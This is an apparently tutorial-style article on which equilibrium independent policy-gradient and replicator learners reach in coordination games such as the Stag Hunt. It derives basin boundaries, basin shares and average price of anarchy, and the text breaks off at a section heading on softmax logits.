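# Basins of attraction in two-player coordination games: which equilibrium independent policy-gradient learners reach

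## Coordination games, independent learners and the question of which equilibrium

In a coordination game, each player does best by matching its choice to the other's, and there are two or more Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone. For example, drivers choosing a side of the road do best to pick the side everyone else uses, and the payoffs are the same whether that side is left or right.

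When drivers choose which side of the road to use, it hardly matters which equilibrium they reach. In other coordination games, one equilibrium pays everybody more than another, and the players can still get stuck in the worse one. Zhang, Shamma and Li (2024), in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most work on training several agents by reward in a shared environment proves convergence to some equilibrium, although rewards can vary drastically between equilibria. The agents' initial policies and learning rule determine which equilibrium they reach. To work out how, one treats learning as a dynamical system, which describes how a pair of policies moves from its starting point to where it settles.

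### The Stag Hunt

The standard example is the Stag Hunt, after a story of Rousseau's. Two hunters each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to go after a stag or a hare. It takes two to catch a stag and one to catch a hare. Take these payoffs, with player 1's first:

| | Player 2: stag | Player 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: stag** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1: hare** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

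Let x be the probability that player 1 chooses stag, and y the probability that player 2 does. Stag pays player 1 an expected 5y. Hare pays 4y + 2(1 − y), which is 2 + 2y. The advantage of stag over hare is the difference,

5y − (2 + 2y) = 3y − 2,

and it is positive exactly when y is above 2/3. That value is the indifference threshold, p*, the probability of the other player choosing stag at which the two actions pay the same. The game is symmetric, so player 2's advantage is 3x − 2 and the threshold is again 2/3. A hunter who thinks the partner is 60% likely to turn up for the stag should hunt hare.

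Both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, since a player who switches to hare alone drops from a payoff of 5 to 4. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, since a player who switches to stag alone drops from 2 to 0. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each player hunts stag with probability 2/3. Both actions then have an expected payoff of 10/3, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. This equilibrium is unstable, because if player 2's probability y of hunting stag rises slightly above 2/3, player 1's best reply is to hunt stag every time.

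The threshold depends on more than the two equilibrium payoffs. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, define a generalised Stag Hunt by h > c ≥ m > g, where h is the payoff for hunting together, g for hunting alone, m for both playing safe and c for playing safe while the partner hunts. Setting the expected payoffs of the two actions equal gives

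p* = (m − g) / ((h − c) + (m − g)),

or 2/(1 + 2) with the numbers above. Cut the 4 in the table to 2 and the threshold falls to 2/5, though the pure equilibria still pay 5 and 2. Conversely, quite different payoffs can come to the same thing. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses a Stag Hunt that pays 4 each for a joint stag, 1 to a lone stag hunter and 3 for hare whatever the other does. The advantage of stag there is 4y + (1 − y) − 3, which is 3y − 2 once more. Agents that learn only from the difference between their two actions will move identically in both games.

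### Better for whom?

Harsanyi and Selten (1988), in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, proposed rational criteria for selecting one equilibrium as the solution of a game. Two of these criteria, payoff dominance and risk dominance, select different equilibria in the Stag Hunt. The payoff-dominant equilibrium, where both players hunt stag, gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium. In a symmetric two-action game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is the better reply to a partner who chooses each action with equal probability. Against such a partner, stag has an expected payoff of 2.5 and hare has 3, so the risk-dominant equilibrium is for both to hunt hare.

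An equivalent test for risk dominance multiplies the two players' losses from deviating alone from each equilibrium. The product is 1 × 1 at stag and 2 × 2 at hare, so hare is risk-dominant. The same is true whenever the threshold p* is above 1/2. (A footnote in Peysakhovich and Lerer reverses this condition.) Harsanyi and Selten held that rational players of the Stag Hunt would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but in 1995 Harsanyi adopted risk dominance as the criterion instead. Their disagreement was about what rational players should do, which is a separate question from where learning agents end up.

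Sometimes neither criterion selects an equilibrium. In Battle of the Sexes, a couple wants to spend the evening together but disagrees about where. If both go to A, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If both go to B, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2. If they go to different places, both get 0. Let x and y be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose A. Player 1's advantage for A is 2y − (1 − y) = 3y − 1, and player 2's is x − 2(1 − x) = 3x − 2, so player 1 prefers A when y > 1/3 and player 2 prefers A when x > 2/3. Neither pure equilibrium is payoff-dominant, and the product of the deviation losses is 2 at both, so neither is risk-dominant. The mixed equilibrium, at x = 2/3 and y = 1/3, is worse for both players than either pure equilibrium, because the couple meets with probability 4/9 and each player's expected payoff is 2/3. If two learners settle on A, the reason must be where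 they started or how they learn, perhaps because one of them learns faster.

### How independent learners move

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation an agent can meet. In a one-shot game with two actions, a policy is a single probability, so a pair of policies (x, y) is a point in the unit square. In the Stag Hunt, both players hunt hare at the corner (0, 0) and both hunt stag at (1, 1).

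A policy gradient method changes the policy in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. Player 1's expected reward in the Stag Hunt is

V₁ = 5xy + 4(1 − x)y + 2(1 − x)(1 − y) = 3xy − 2x + 2y + 2,

and its derivative with respect to x is 3y − 2, the advantage of stag again. Gradient ascent therefore raises x when y is above 2/3 and lowers it when y is below.

An agent can estimate its payoff gradient without knowing the payoff table. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, describe the usual estimator, REINFORCE: play, collect the reward, and multiply it by the derivative of the logarithm of the probability of the action taken. If x is the agent's probability of playing stag and y is the other player's, the estimate is reward/x after playing stag and −reward/(1 − x) after playing hare. Averaged over both players'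 random choices, it is x · (5y/x) − (1 − x) · (2 + 2y)/(1 − x), which equals 3y − 2. Single estimates are noisy, and the bound they give for the noise grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero. An agent that applies the update to the probability itself, and keeps it between 0 and 1, is doing direct gradient ascent. Neural-network agents more often adjust an unbounded number that a softmax function turns into a probability, which makes the speed of learning also depend on the current probability.

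Independent learners are agents that each update their own policy on their own reward and treat the other agent as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán explains what is right and wrong about this assumption. If the partner's policy is fixed, the game becomes a bandit, a choice between two levers with unknown average payoffs. When the partner always plays stag, stag yields 5 and hare yields 4. When the partner always plays hare, stag yields 0 and hare yields 2. The better lever therefore depends on the partner's policy, and in a real training run the partner is learning too.

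Independent learners also ignore how their own changes affect the other player. The derivative of V₁ with respect to y is 3x + 2, which is always positive, so player 1 gains whenever player 2 hunts stag more often. Player 2 ignores this and follows its own gradient, 3x − 2. Suppose both start by hunting stag with probability one half, where each earns 2.75 on average. Hare is better for each by 0.5, so each shifts towards it, which lowers the other's payoff seven times as fast as it raises its own. They continue until both always hunt hare and earn 2. Each update improves the payoff of the agent that makes it, given the partner's current policy, but both agents end up earning less than they did at the start.

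With a learning rate α, one round of direct gradient ascent adds α(3y − 2) to x and α(3x − 2) to y. If α is small, the sequence of little jumps is close to a smooth curve, and it is easier to study the curve. Measure time as α multiplied by the number of updates, and the limit is a pair of differential equations:

dx/dt = 3y − 2,  dy/dt = 3x − 2.

The differential equation gives the path the policies follow but not the number of updates they need. For example, policies that start at one half are 1/6 below the threshold. Each update multiplies this distance by 1 + 3α, and the policies reach zero when it has quadrupled. That takes 47 updates at α = 0.01 and 463 at α = 0.001, along the same diagonal line to the same corner.

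Replacing the learning process with a differential equation has a limit that matters later, when the gradients are noisy. Cross learning is a simple rule that reinforces whichever action was just rewarded. Garrido-Merchán reviews a theorem by Börgers and Sarin that, as the step size shrinks, Cross learning's random process converges to the solution of a differential equation over any fixed, finite stretch of time. The theorem does not cover what happens if the agents learn forever, and an unlikely run of bad luck becomes likely over a long enough time.

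### Basins, and what can be known without solving anything

The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting policy pairs from which learning ends there. In the Stag Hunt, the stag and hare basins fill the square of policy pairs except for the curve that divides them, called the separatrix, which runs through the mixed equilibrium at (2/3, 2/3). A noiseless pair of learners that started exactly on this curve would reach neither pure equilibrium, but this is not to be expected in practice. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) showed that gradient-based learners avoid a non-negligible subset of Nash equilibria, and the mixed equilibrium here shows why. If both probabilities rise slightly above 2/3, both advantages become positive and the probabilities keep rising, while if both fall slightly below 2/3, they keep falling.

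The same reasoning determines the outcome for more than half of the square. If x and y are both above 2/3, both advantages are positive, so both probabilities keep rising until the players reach stag. If both are below 2/3, both probabilities keep falling until the players reach hare. Peysakhovich and Lerer make the argument in terms of beliefs, where each player estimates how likely the partner is to hunt, plays the best response to that estimate, and revises it towards what the partner does. The argument also holds for policies, under any noiseless rule that always shifts probability towards the action that is currently better.

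Only the mixed cases depend on the details of the learning rule. If x = 0.9 and y = 0.4, player 1's advantage for stag is −0.8, so x falls, and player 2's is +0.7, so y rises. If y rises above 2/3 before x falls below it, both players go to stag. If x falls below 2/3 first, both go to hare. Under direct gradient ascent with equal learning rates, x crosses first and the pair ends at hare. Doubling player 2's learning rate makes the same start end at stag. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) reports that, for a different kind of learner in a repeated game, the policy learning rate can also change the basins, and with them the probability of learning each equilibrium, without changing the set of equilibria.

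The basin share of an equilibrium is the probability that a starting point, drawn from a stated distribution, lies in its basin. Changing the distribution can move the share from zero to one even though the basins stay the same. If the starting points are spread evenly over the square, the region where both players are above 2/3 has area 1/9, the region where both are below has area 4/9, and the mixed cases make up the other 4/9. The share of stag therefore lies between 1/9 and 5/9 for every noiseless rule of the kind just described, and the exact figure depends on where the separatrix runs through the mixed cases. If each player instead starts between 0.4 and 0.6, as an agent with no strong initial preference might, the share of stag is zero. If both start between 0.7 and 1, it is one.

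*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary policy gradient on a Stag Hunt reached the cooperative equilibrium from 27.0% of the starting points on a 21 × 21 grid. This is the basin's share of evenly spaced starting points, so agents initialised differently would probably reach that equilibrium at a different rate.

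The payoffs alone do not guarantee that the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin, although this is a common claim that Peysakhovich and Lerer repeat. If agents raised their probability of stag quickly and lowered it slowly, nearly every mixed start would end at stag. With evenly spread starts, stag's share would then be close to its upper bound of 5/9, more than half, even though hare is risk-dominant. The claim is a good guess for learning rules that don't favour either action.

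### What a convergence proof leaves open

*Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2000) studies gradient ascent on expected payoff in games with two players and two actions. It proves that the players either converge to a Nash equilibrium or earn average payoffs that converge to those of one. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium they reach. In the Stag Hunt, a run that ends with payoffs of 5 each and a run that ends with payoffs of 2 each both satisfy it.

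Giannou and colleagues study stochastic games, a much wider setting in which the players' actions also move them between states, and they allow for noisy gradients. They call an equilibrium stable if, at every other policy pair close enough to it, the gradient points at least partly back towards it, meaning that the inner product of the gradient with the displacement from the equilibrium is negative. They prove that every stable equilibrium has a neighbourhood from which policy gradient converges to it with probability as close to 1 as one likes, provided the step sizes start small enough and shrink on a suitable schedule.

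Both pure equilibria of the Stag Hunt pass the test. Around hare the displacement is (x, y), and the inner product is x(3y − 2) + y(3x − 2) = 6xy − 2x − 2y, which is negative when x and y are small. Around stag, with a = 1 − x and b = 1 − y, it is 6ab − a − b, which is negative when a and b are small. The theorem therefore applies at each corner, but it does not give the size of either neighbourhood. Giannou and colleagues write that, with several equilibria, the best one can hope for is a local result, conditioned on the basin of attraction. Noise weakens even this local result, because from any starting point, however close to the equilibrium, there is some chance that unlucky samples will drive the learners out of the basin permanently.

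In a game this small one can measure the neighbourhoods, at least for noiseless direct gradient ascent. Wherever the inner product for an equilibrium is negative, the distance to that equilibrium is shrinking. So if it is negative throughout a disc around a corner, learners that start in the disc never leave it, and the disc lies inside the basin. For both corners the condition first fails at the mixed equilibrium, x = y = 2/3, which is 0.943 from the hare corner and 0.471 from the stag corner. The two quarter-discs with these radii touch there and cover 69.8% and 17.5% of the square, respectively.

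The remaining 12.7% of starting points lie in two patches around the corners where one player hunts stag and the other hare. At the corner x = 1, y = 0, a small gradient step lowers x by 2α and raises y by α. This moves the pair closer to both equilibria, so the local test cannot determine which one they reach. That requires following the whole trajectory or finding the separatrix.

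## How to find the boundary between two basins

When the two hunters start on opposite sides of the 2/3 threshold, the outcome depends on who crosses it first, so the boundary between the basins depends on how fast the learning rule moves each probability.

### One equation for many learning rules

Many learning rules, applied to the Stag Hunt, fit the form

dx/dt = f(x)(3y − 2),  dy/dt = f(y)(3x − 2),

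where f is positive everywhere strictly between 0 and 1. The bracket is the advantage of stag over hare, and it sets the direction of movement. The factor f depends only on the player's own current probability, and it scales the speed.

Direct gradient ascent has f = 1. Replicator dynamics, a standard model in evolutionary game theory, makes an action's probability grow in proportion to itself and to its advantage over the player's average payoff. Player 1's average is 5xy + (1 − x)(2 + 2y), so stag beats the average by (1 − x)(3y − 2), and

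dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3y − 2).

Here f(x) = x(1 − x), which is largest at x = 1/2 and zero at x = 0 and x = 1. A player that is almost certain to hunt stag therefore moves away from stag slowly, no matter how bad a choice stag has become.

Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues (2024), in *Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games*, put both rules into one family, the q-replicator dynamics. In a two-action game its factor is

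f(x) = xᵠ(1 − x)ᵠ / (xᵠ + (1 − x)ᵠ).

Setting q = 1 gives the replicator dynamics, and q = 0 gives f = 1/2, which is direct ascent along the same paths at half the speed. Gradient ascent on a softmax logit has a different f, which is smaller than the replicator's near 0 and 1.

### The hill that both learners climb

Consider the function

Φ = 3xy − 2x − 2y.

Its derivative with respect to x is 3y − 2 and its derivative with respect to y is 3x − 2, so along any trajectory

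dΦ/dt = f(x)(3y − 2)² + f(y)(3x − 2)².

Neither term can be negative, so Φ rises until the learners stop moving. They cannot cycle, because a cycle would have to bring Φ back down. A function that always rises in this way is called a potential. The choice of f changes how fast Φ rises but not Φ itself.

Φ differs from player 1's expected payoff V₁ by 4y + 2, which depends only on player 2's policy, so V₁ and Φ change by the same amount when player 1 changes its own policy. The same holds for player 2's payoff and policy. Φ leaves out each player's effect on the other's payoff, which independent learners also ignore. Φ is 0 at hare and −1 at stag, so hare is the higher peak even though its payoff is 2 and stag's is 5. The gap of 1 is the difference between the losses from deviating alone, 2 at hare and 1 at stag, so the risk-dominant equilibrium always has the higher peak in a symmetric two-action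 game.

The height of a peak does not determine the size of its basin. Since Φ is −4/3 at the mixed equilibrium, one can rewrite the potential as

Φ + 4/3 = 3(x − 2/3)(y − 2/3).

Φ is above −4/3 when both players are on the same side of the threshold and below −4/3 when they are on opposite sides. Because Φ cannot decrease, a pair that starts on the same side stays on that side, which also follows from the signs of the two advantages. The potential does not determine where a pair that starts on opposite sides ends up.

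The stag and hare equilibria are also stable under every factor f and attract nearby starting points. The only rest point inside the square is (2/3, 2/3). Replicator dynamics adds rest points at (1, 0) and (0, 1), since an action with probability zero stays at zero, but those corners repel every nearby starting point inside the square.

### The saddle between the basins

Near the mixed equilibrium, write x = 2/3 + u and y = 2/3 + v with u and v small. To first order,

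du/dt = 3f(2/3)·v,  dv/dt = 3f(2/3)·u.

Adding the two equations shows that u + v grows at the rate 3f(2/3), and subtracting them shows that u − v shrinks at the same rate. The eigenvalues of the linearised system are therefore ±3f(2/3), which is ±3 for direct ascent and ±2/3 for the replicator. The equilibrium is a saddle because deviations from it grow in one direction and shrink in another. They grow when both players shift equally towards the same action, and shrink when one shifts towards stag and the other shifts equally towards hare.

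The separatrix is the set of starting points from which learning ends at the saddle. It crosses the diagonal at a right angle for every f, because the shrinking direction is always (1, −1). Learning takes a long time to settle when it starts close to the separatrix. A pair that starts 0.001 from the saddle along the diagonal takes roughly 150 updates of direct ascent at a learning rate of 0.01 to get 0.1 away, and roughly 690 with the replicator.

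When no formula for the separatrix is available, a computer can also trace it from the saddle. Running the equations backwards in time from a point a tiny distance from (2/3, 2/3) in the direction (1, −1) traces the separatrix outwards. Small numerical errors die out because the direction that grows in forward time shrinks in reverse. This works for any smooth two-dimensional flow with a saddle between two basins.

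### A quantity that stays constant

For the flows above there is also an exact method. Dividing dy/dt by dx/dt removes time and leaves an equation for the shape of the path, in which x and y separate:

(3y − 2)/f(y) · dy = (3x − 2)/f(x) · dx.

Let H be the function with H′(x) = (x − 2/3)/f(x) and H(2/3) = 0. Then H(x) − H(y) is constant along every trajectory, because its time derivative is (x − 2/3)(3y − 2) − (y − 2/3)(3x − 2), which is zero.

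The conserved quantity is zero at the mixed equilibrium, so H(x) = H(y) at every point on a trajectory that ends there. The diagonal x = y satisfies this equation, but trajectories on it move away from the equilibrium, which is a saddle. The separatrix is the other branch of solutions, where x and y lie on opposite sides of 2/3. This branch exists because H has its minimum at 2/3 and rises on both sides, so each value it takes on one side also occurs on the other.

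H also determines which equilibrium the players reach when they start on opposite sides of 2/3. Suppose x starts above 2/3 and y starts below. Both players move towards 2/3, and H(x) and H(y) fall by equal amounts because their difference is fixed. The player with the smaller H therefore reaches 2/3 first. If that is player 2, both players are then on the stag side and end at stag. So a mixed start leads to stag exactly when the player who starts above 2/3 has the larger H.

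### Direct ascent gives a straight line

With f = 1, H(x) is (x − 2/3)²/2, and

H(x) − H(y) = ½(x − y)(x + y − 4/3).

The separatrix is the line x + y = 4/3. Starting points with x + y > 4/3 go to stag, and those with a smaller sum go to hare. The corner x = 1, y = 0, which the local stability test left open, therefore leads to hare. The stag basin is a right triangle at the corner (1, 1) with two sides of length 2/3, so its area is 2/9. If starting points are spread evenly over the square, stag's basin share is 22.2%.

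For a symmetric game with threshold p*, the boundary between the basins is the line x + y = 2p*. The stag basin's share is 2(1 − p*)² when p* is at least 1/2 and 1 − 2p*² when p* is below 1/2. Cutting the 4 in the payoff table to 2 lowers the threshold to 2/5 and raises stag's share from 22.2% to 68%.

The line x + y = 4/3 is also the exact boundary for updates of finite size. Each round of direct ascent multiplies x + y − 4/3 by 1 + 3α, so x + y stays on the same side of 4/3. Clipping at 0 and 1 does not change this for learning rates below 1/3.

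### The replicator gives a curve

With f(x) = x(1 − x), integrating H′ gives H(x) = −⅓ ln(x²(1 − x)) plus a constant. The condition H(x) = H(y) becomes

x²(1 − x) = y²(1 − y).

Dividing out the factor x − y, which is zero on the diagonal, leaves x² + xy + y² = x + y. This is an ellipse, and the separatrix is its arc from (0, 1) through (2/3, 2/3) to (1, 0).

Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, proved the full result for this same Stag Hunt. Solving the ellipse for y, they describe the separatrix as

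y = ½(1 − x + √(1 + 2x − 3x²)).

Starts above the curve go to stag, and starts below it go to hare. The hare basin has area (9 + 2√3π)/27 ≈ 0.7364 and the stag basin has area (18 − 2√3π)/27 ≈ 0.2636. (One sentence in the paper describes the mixed equilibrium as hare with probability 2/3, but the proof correctly uses stag with probability 2/3.)

Integrating the boundary curve from x = 0 to x = 1 gives the hare basin's share of the unit square. The term ½(1 − x) contributes 1/4. The expression under the root equals 4/3 − 3(x − 1/3)², so the square-root term traces part of an ellipse, and the area under it is 1/12 + 2√3π/27. The total is 1/3 + 2√3π/27.

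The replicator's stag basin contains the stag basin of direct ascent. On the ellipse, with s = x + y, the product xy equals s² − s. Since xy is never more than s²/4, s is never more than 4/3, so the ellipse lies below the line s = 4/3 and touches it only at the saddle. About 4% of starts lie between the ellipse and the line. For example, the start x = 0.9, y = 0.4 ends at hare under direct ascent. Under the replicator, x²(1 − x) is 0.081 for player 1 and the same expression in y is 0.096 for player 2, so player 1 has the larger H and the pair ends at stag.

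The shape of f causes this. From this start, player 1 moves away from stag at a speed scaled by 0.09, and player 2 moves towards it at a speed scaled by 0.24. When the threshold is above one half, a player above it is closer to an end of the interval than a player equally far below it, so the replicator slows the player leaving stag more than the player joining it. When the threshold is below one half, the bias reverses.

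The size of the effect for other thresholds takes one more calculation. With w = p*/(1 − p*), the replicator's separatrix satisfies xʷ(1 − x) = yʷ(1 − y). Substituting y = tx gives x = (1 − tʷ)/(1 − tʷ⁺¹), and the hare share is the integral of x² over t from 0 to 1. Evaluating it numerically gives these shares for stag:

| Threshold p* | Direct ascent | Replicator |
|---|---|---|
| 2/5 | 68.0% | 64.5% |
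| 1/2 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 3/5 | 32.0% | 35.5% |
| 2/3 | 22.2% | 26.4% |
| 3/4 | 12.5% | 16.1% |

Sakos and colleagues proved that, in symmetric two-action potential games, direct ascent (q = 0) does at least as well on average as the replicator (q = 1) if and only if the payoff-dominant equilibrium is also risk-dominant. Their plots for other values of q suggest that, as q increases, the basin of the payoff-dominant equilibrium shrinks steadily when that equilibrium is risk-dominant and grows steadily when it is not. They proved only the comparison between q = 0 and q = 1.

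### Why the mixed equilibrium gets no share

A curve has no area, so a randomly drawn start has probability zero of ending at the mixed equilibrium. Panageas and Piliouras proved that the set of starts from which the replicator converges to an unstable equilibrium also has measure zero in every network of two-player coordination games in which partners receive identical payoffs, and in congestion games with linear costs.

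The centre-stable manifold theorem from dynamical systems shows that the points which stay near an unstable equilibrium forever lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, and therefore zero volume. Any start that converges to the equilibrium must enter that surface at some whole-numbered time and stay on it. The set of such starts therefore lies in the union of the surface's images when the flow runs backwards for one unit of time, two units, and so on. The flow is smooth and reversible, so each image also has zero volume, and so does their countable union.

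Larger games can have a continuum of unstable equilibria. Each has a basin of zero volume, but the union of uncountably many such basins could have positive volume. To rule this out, the proof covers the continuum with finitely many neighbourhoods and applies the argument to each.

### What a random start earns

Once the basin shares are known, one can calculate learners' average payoff. The price of anarchy, a standard measure in algorithmic game theory, is the best possible total payoff divided by the total payoff at the worst equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt it is 5/2. Panageas and Piliouras define an average price of anarchy, which replaces the worst equilibrium with an average over equilibria weighted by their basin shares. In the Stag Hunt, each player's expected payoff under the replicator is 0.2636 × 5 + 0.7364 × 2 = 2.79, so the average price of anarchy is 1.79. Under direct ascent,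 the expected payoff is 2.67 and the average price of anarchy is 1.88.

Panageas and Piliouras calculated the average price of anarchy for a different class of games, in which both players get 1 for matching on one action, w for matching on the other, and nothing for failing to match. The game with w = 2 is the Stag Hunt with 4 subtracted from each player's payoff whenever the partner hunts stag. The subtraction leaves the advantage 3y − 2 unchanged, so the two games have the same trajectories, but hare is now the better equilibrium as well as the one with the larger basin. The average price of anarchy in this game is 2/1.7364 = 1.15. Panageas and Piliouras prove that its worst value over all w is between 1.15 and 1.21, although the ordinary price of anarchy grows without limit as w does.

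The average price of anarchy is therefore 1.79 in one game and 1.15 in the other, even though the learning is identical. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, criticise the ordinary price of anarchy because shifting payoffs can make it arbitrarily large without changing how anybody learns. They also object that worst-case ratios often rest on unstable equilibria that learners reach from almost no starting point. The average version avoids that problem, but unlike basin shares, it still depends on where zero is on the payoff scale.

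### Games in which the players differ

The method does not need symmetry. Hofbauer, in *Equilibrium Selection*, a set of lecture slides, writes the replicator flow for any two-action coordination game as

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(y − q),  dy/dt = r·y(1 − y)(x − p).

Here q is player 1's indifference threshold, p is player 2's, and r measures player 2's stakes relative to player 1's. Separating the variables as before shows that rHₚ(x) − H_q(y) is constant, where Hₚ(x) = p ln(p/x) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − x)) and H_q is the same function with q in place of p.

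In Battle of the Sexes, where the thresholds are q = 1/3 and p = 2/3 and the stakes are equal, the separatrix is the line x + y = 1, on which dx/dt + dy/dt = 0. The two basins are mirror images, and each covers half the square. Without noise, two learners that both start at 1/2 move along the separatrix to the mixed equilibrium. Direct ascent has the same separatrix in this game because the cancellation requires only that f(x) = f(1 − x).

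Zhang and Hofbauer (2015), in *Equilibrium selection via replicator dynamics in 2 × 2 coordination games*, compared risk dominance with two other criteria for choosing between the equilibria of such games. An equilibrium is basin-dominant if it has the largest basin, and centroid-dominant if the dynamics lead to it when both players start by mixing evenly. Zhang and Hofbauer proved that an equilibrium that is both risk-dominant and centroid-dominant has the largest basin, and that the equilibrium with the largest basin is risk-dominant, centroid-dominant or both.

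In a symmetric game, learners that start from an even mix of actions reach the risk-dominant equilibrium. Risk dominance and centroid dominance therefore select the same equilibrium, which has the larger basin, so the common claim that risk dominance predicts basin size holds for the replicator.

In asymmetric games the claim can fail. Suppose player 1 gets 2 when both choose A and 3 when both choose B, while player 2 gets 4 and 1 respectively, and both get nothing if their choices differ. The products of the deviation losses are 8 at A and 3 at B, so A is risk-dominant. Player 1 prefers A when player 2's probability of A, q, is above 0.6, and player 2 prefers A when player 1's probability of A, p, is above 0.2. Here r is 1. From an even mix, q rises by the required 0.1 before p falls by 0.3, so the pair ends at A.

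Dividing player 2's payoffs by ten leaves the equilibria and the comparison of products unchanged, but player 2 learns ten times more slowly, as if its learning rate were lower. An even mix now leads to B, because the conserved quantity implies this whenever r is below 0.104. As r shrinks towards zero, player 1 settles before player 2 has moved, and the outcome depends only on whether player 2 started above 0.6. A's share then approaches 40%, so A has the smaller basin even though it is risk-dominant.

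### Other learning rules

Golman and Page (2009), in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, compared replicator dynamics with best-response dynamics, in which players move steadily towards whichever action is currently the best reply. They model one large population whose members meet at random, so a two-action game has one variable, the share choosing stag. Both rules increase this share when it is above the threshold and decrease it when it is below, so their basins are identical.

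These rules all agree in the single-population model, which covers only the diagonal of the square, but they differ for two separate learners. Under best-response dynamics, a player moving towards stag follows dx/dt = 1 − x and one moving towards hare follows dx/dt = −x. If x starts above 2/3 and y below, x takes time ln(3x/2) to fall to the threshold and y takes ln(3(1 − y)) to rise to it. The pair ends at stag if y reaches the threshold first, which happens when y > 1 − x/2. Adding up the areas of all starting points that lead to stag gives 1/6 of the square, or 16.7%, which is less than under direct ascent or the replicator.

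With three actions, the rules can lead to different equilibria from the same start, even in a single population. Golman and Page constructed a family of games, indexed by N, in which the fraction of starts that lead to the same equilibrium under both rules shrinks to zero as N grows. Actions 1 and 2 are both equilibria, with payoffs of 1 and 2. Action 3 always pays 0. Action 2 pays 2 − N³ against action 1, which is a large loss when N is large.

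When N is large, both equilibrium actions have negative payoffs from almost any start, so action 3 is the best reply. Best-response dynamics moves the population towards action 3, and actions 1 and 2 become rarer in equal proportion. Once action 1 is rare enough, action 2's payoff is no longer negative, and action 2 takes over. Under replicator dynamics, an action's share grows when its payoff is above the population average. Action 2's very large losses pull that average below action 1's payoff, so action 1 takes over instead.

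Golman and Page also give a version closer to the Stag Hunt, which adds a predatory action and a defenceless one to hare and stag. The predatory action earns N² against the defenceless one. Hare earns 2 against anything, and stag earns N + 1 against stag and 1 otherwise. For large N, almost every start leads to hare under best-response dynamics and to stag under replicator dynamics. Under best-response dynamics, everyone switches to the predatory action, and by the time the defenceless players are gone, stag hunters are too rare for stag to earn more than hare. Under replicator dynamics, stag hunters keep multiplying as long as they make up at least 1/N of the population. The predatory and defenceless actions disappear in both cases, but they determine which equilibrium the population reaches.

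*Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* builds on these games by mixing learning rules within one population. In one class of coordination games, adding even a small amount of a second rule changes which equilibrium the population reaches.

### Where the method stops

The calculation worked because dx/dt was a function of x multiplied by a function of y. With several states, a player has one probability for each state, and the gradient for each probability usually depends on the player's own probabilities in the other states, so the variables no longer separate.

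Panageas and Piliouras show that some games with more players or actions also have a conserved quantity. These are networks of coordination games in which the players form two groups, each player plays only with members of the other group, and in some equilibrium every player mixes over all their actions. The conserved quantity is one group's total cross-entropy between each player's equilibrium strategy and current policy, minus the other group's total. In the Stag Hunt this is again H(x) − H(y).

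When each player has three actions, one conserved quantity is not enough to find the boundary. The two players' policies have four free probabilities, so a surface that separates basins must have three dimensions. In a game where the players earn something only by matching, learners converge to the equilibrium that mixes all three actions from only a two-dimensional set of starting points, which has too few dimensions to separate basins. The boundaries are made up of starting points from which learners converge to the equilibria that mix two actions, and the conserved quantity varies along these boundaries.

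Panageas and Piliouras solved one larger case, a star network in which a central player plays a two-action coordination game with each of n others. They found n conserved quantities, which are enough to work out where learning ends from any starting point without simulating it. The average price of anarchy in these games is at most 1.42 for any number of players.

For general games, *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (Hirota, 2026) gives a condition that guarantees convergence to a chosen target equilibrium, rather than the exact boundary. For each player, the method tracks the logarithm of the ratio between the target action's probability and that of its strongest competitor. The payoffs give a lower bound on how fast this log-ratio grows, and the bound depends only on the other player's log-ratio. Replacing the true growth rates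 with these bounds gives a two-variable system with a conserved quantity. If this simplified system reaches the target, so does the real one. The method recovers the whole basin when each player has two actions, since the bounds are then exact, but only part of it when there are more.

Hirota tested this on 100 random games of each size, with 2,000 random starts per game. The last column counts starts that at least one of 16 variants of the test could certify:

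| Actions per player | Starts that reach the target | Certified by the basic test | Certified by any variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.3% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| 3 | 83.2% | 47.5% | 55.4% |
| 4 | 68.1% | 7.2% | 14.0% |
| 5 | 55.9% | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| 6 | 56.9% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The test is still useful during a run, because every trajectory that converges to the target eventually enters the certified region. With four to six actions, the basic test took about 70% as long as a simpler test to certify the outcome, and the variants together took about 40% as long.

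Sakos and colleagues note that computing basins is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no efficient method that works for all games. For games with up to 20 actions, they ran direct ascent and the replicator from 1,000 starts in each of 100 random games and counted where the runs ended. Players earned a payoff only when their actions matched, and equilibria with higher payoffs were also less risky. Direct ascent did better throughout, with an average price of anarchy of 1.11 against 1.21 at 20 actions. These results extend the two-action theorem to more actions, but only for games without the Stag Hunt's conflict between payoff and risk.

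## How softmax logits move the boundary

An agent that learns through a softmax adjusts an unbounded number θ, called a logit. With two actions, the probability of hunting stag is x = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so a logit of 0 gives one half, 2.2 gives about 0.9 and −2.2 gives about 0.1. Learning through a softmax changes the speed factor f, which moves the boundary between the basins, but leaves the payoffs and equilibria of the Stag Hunt unchanged.

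### Two factors of x(1 − x)

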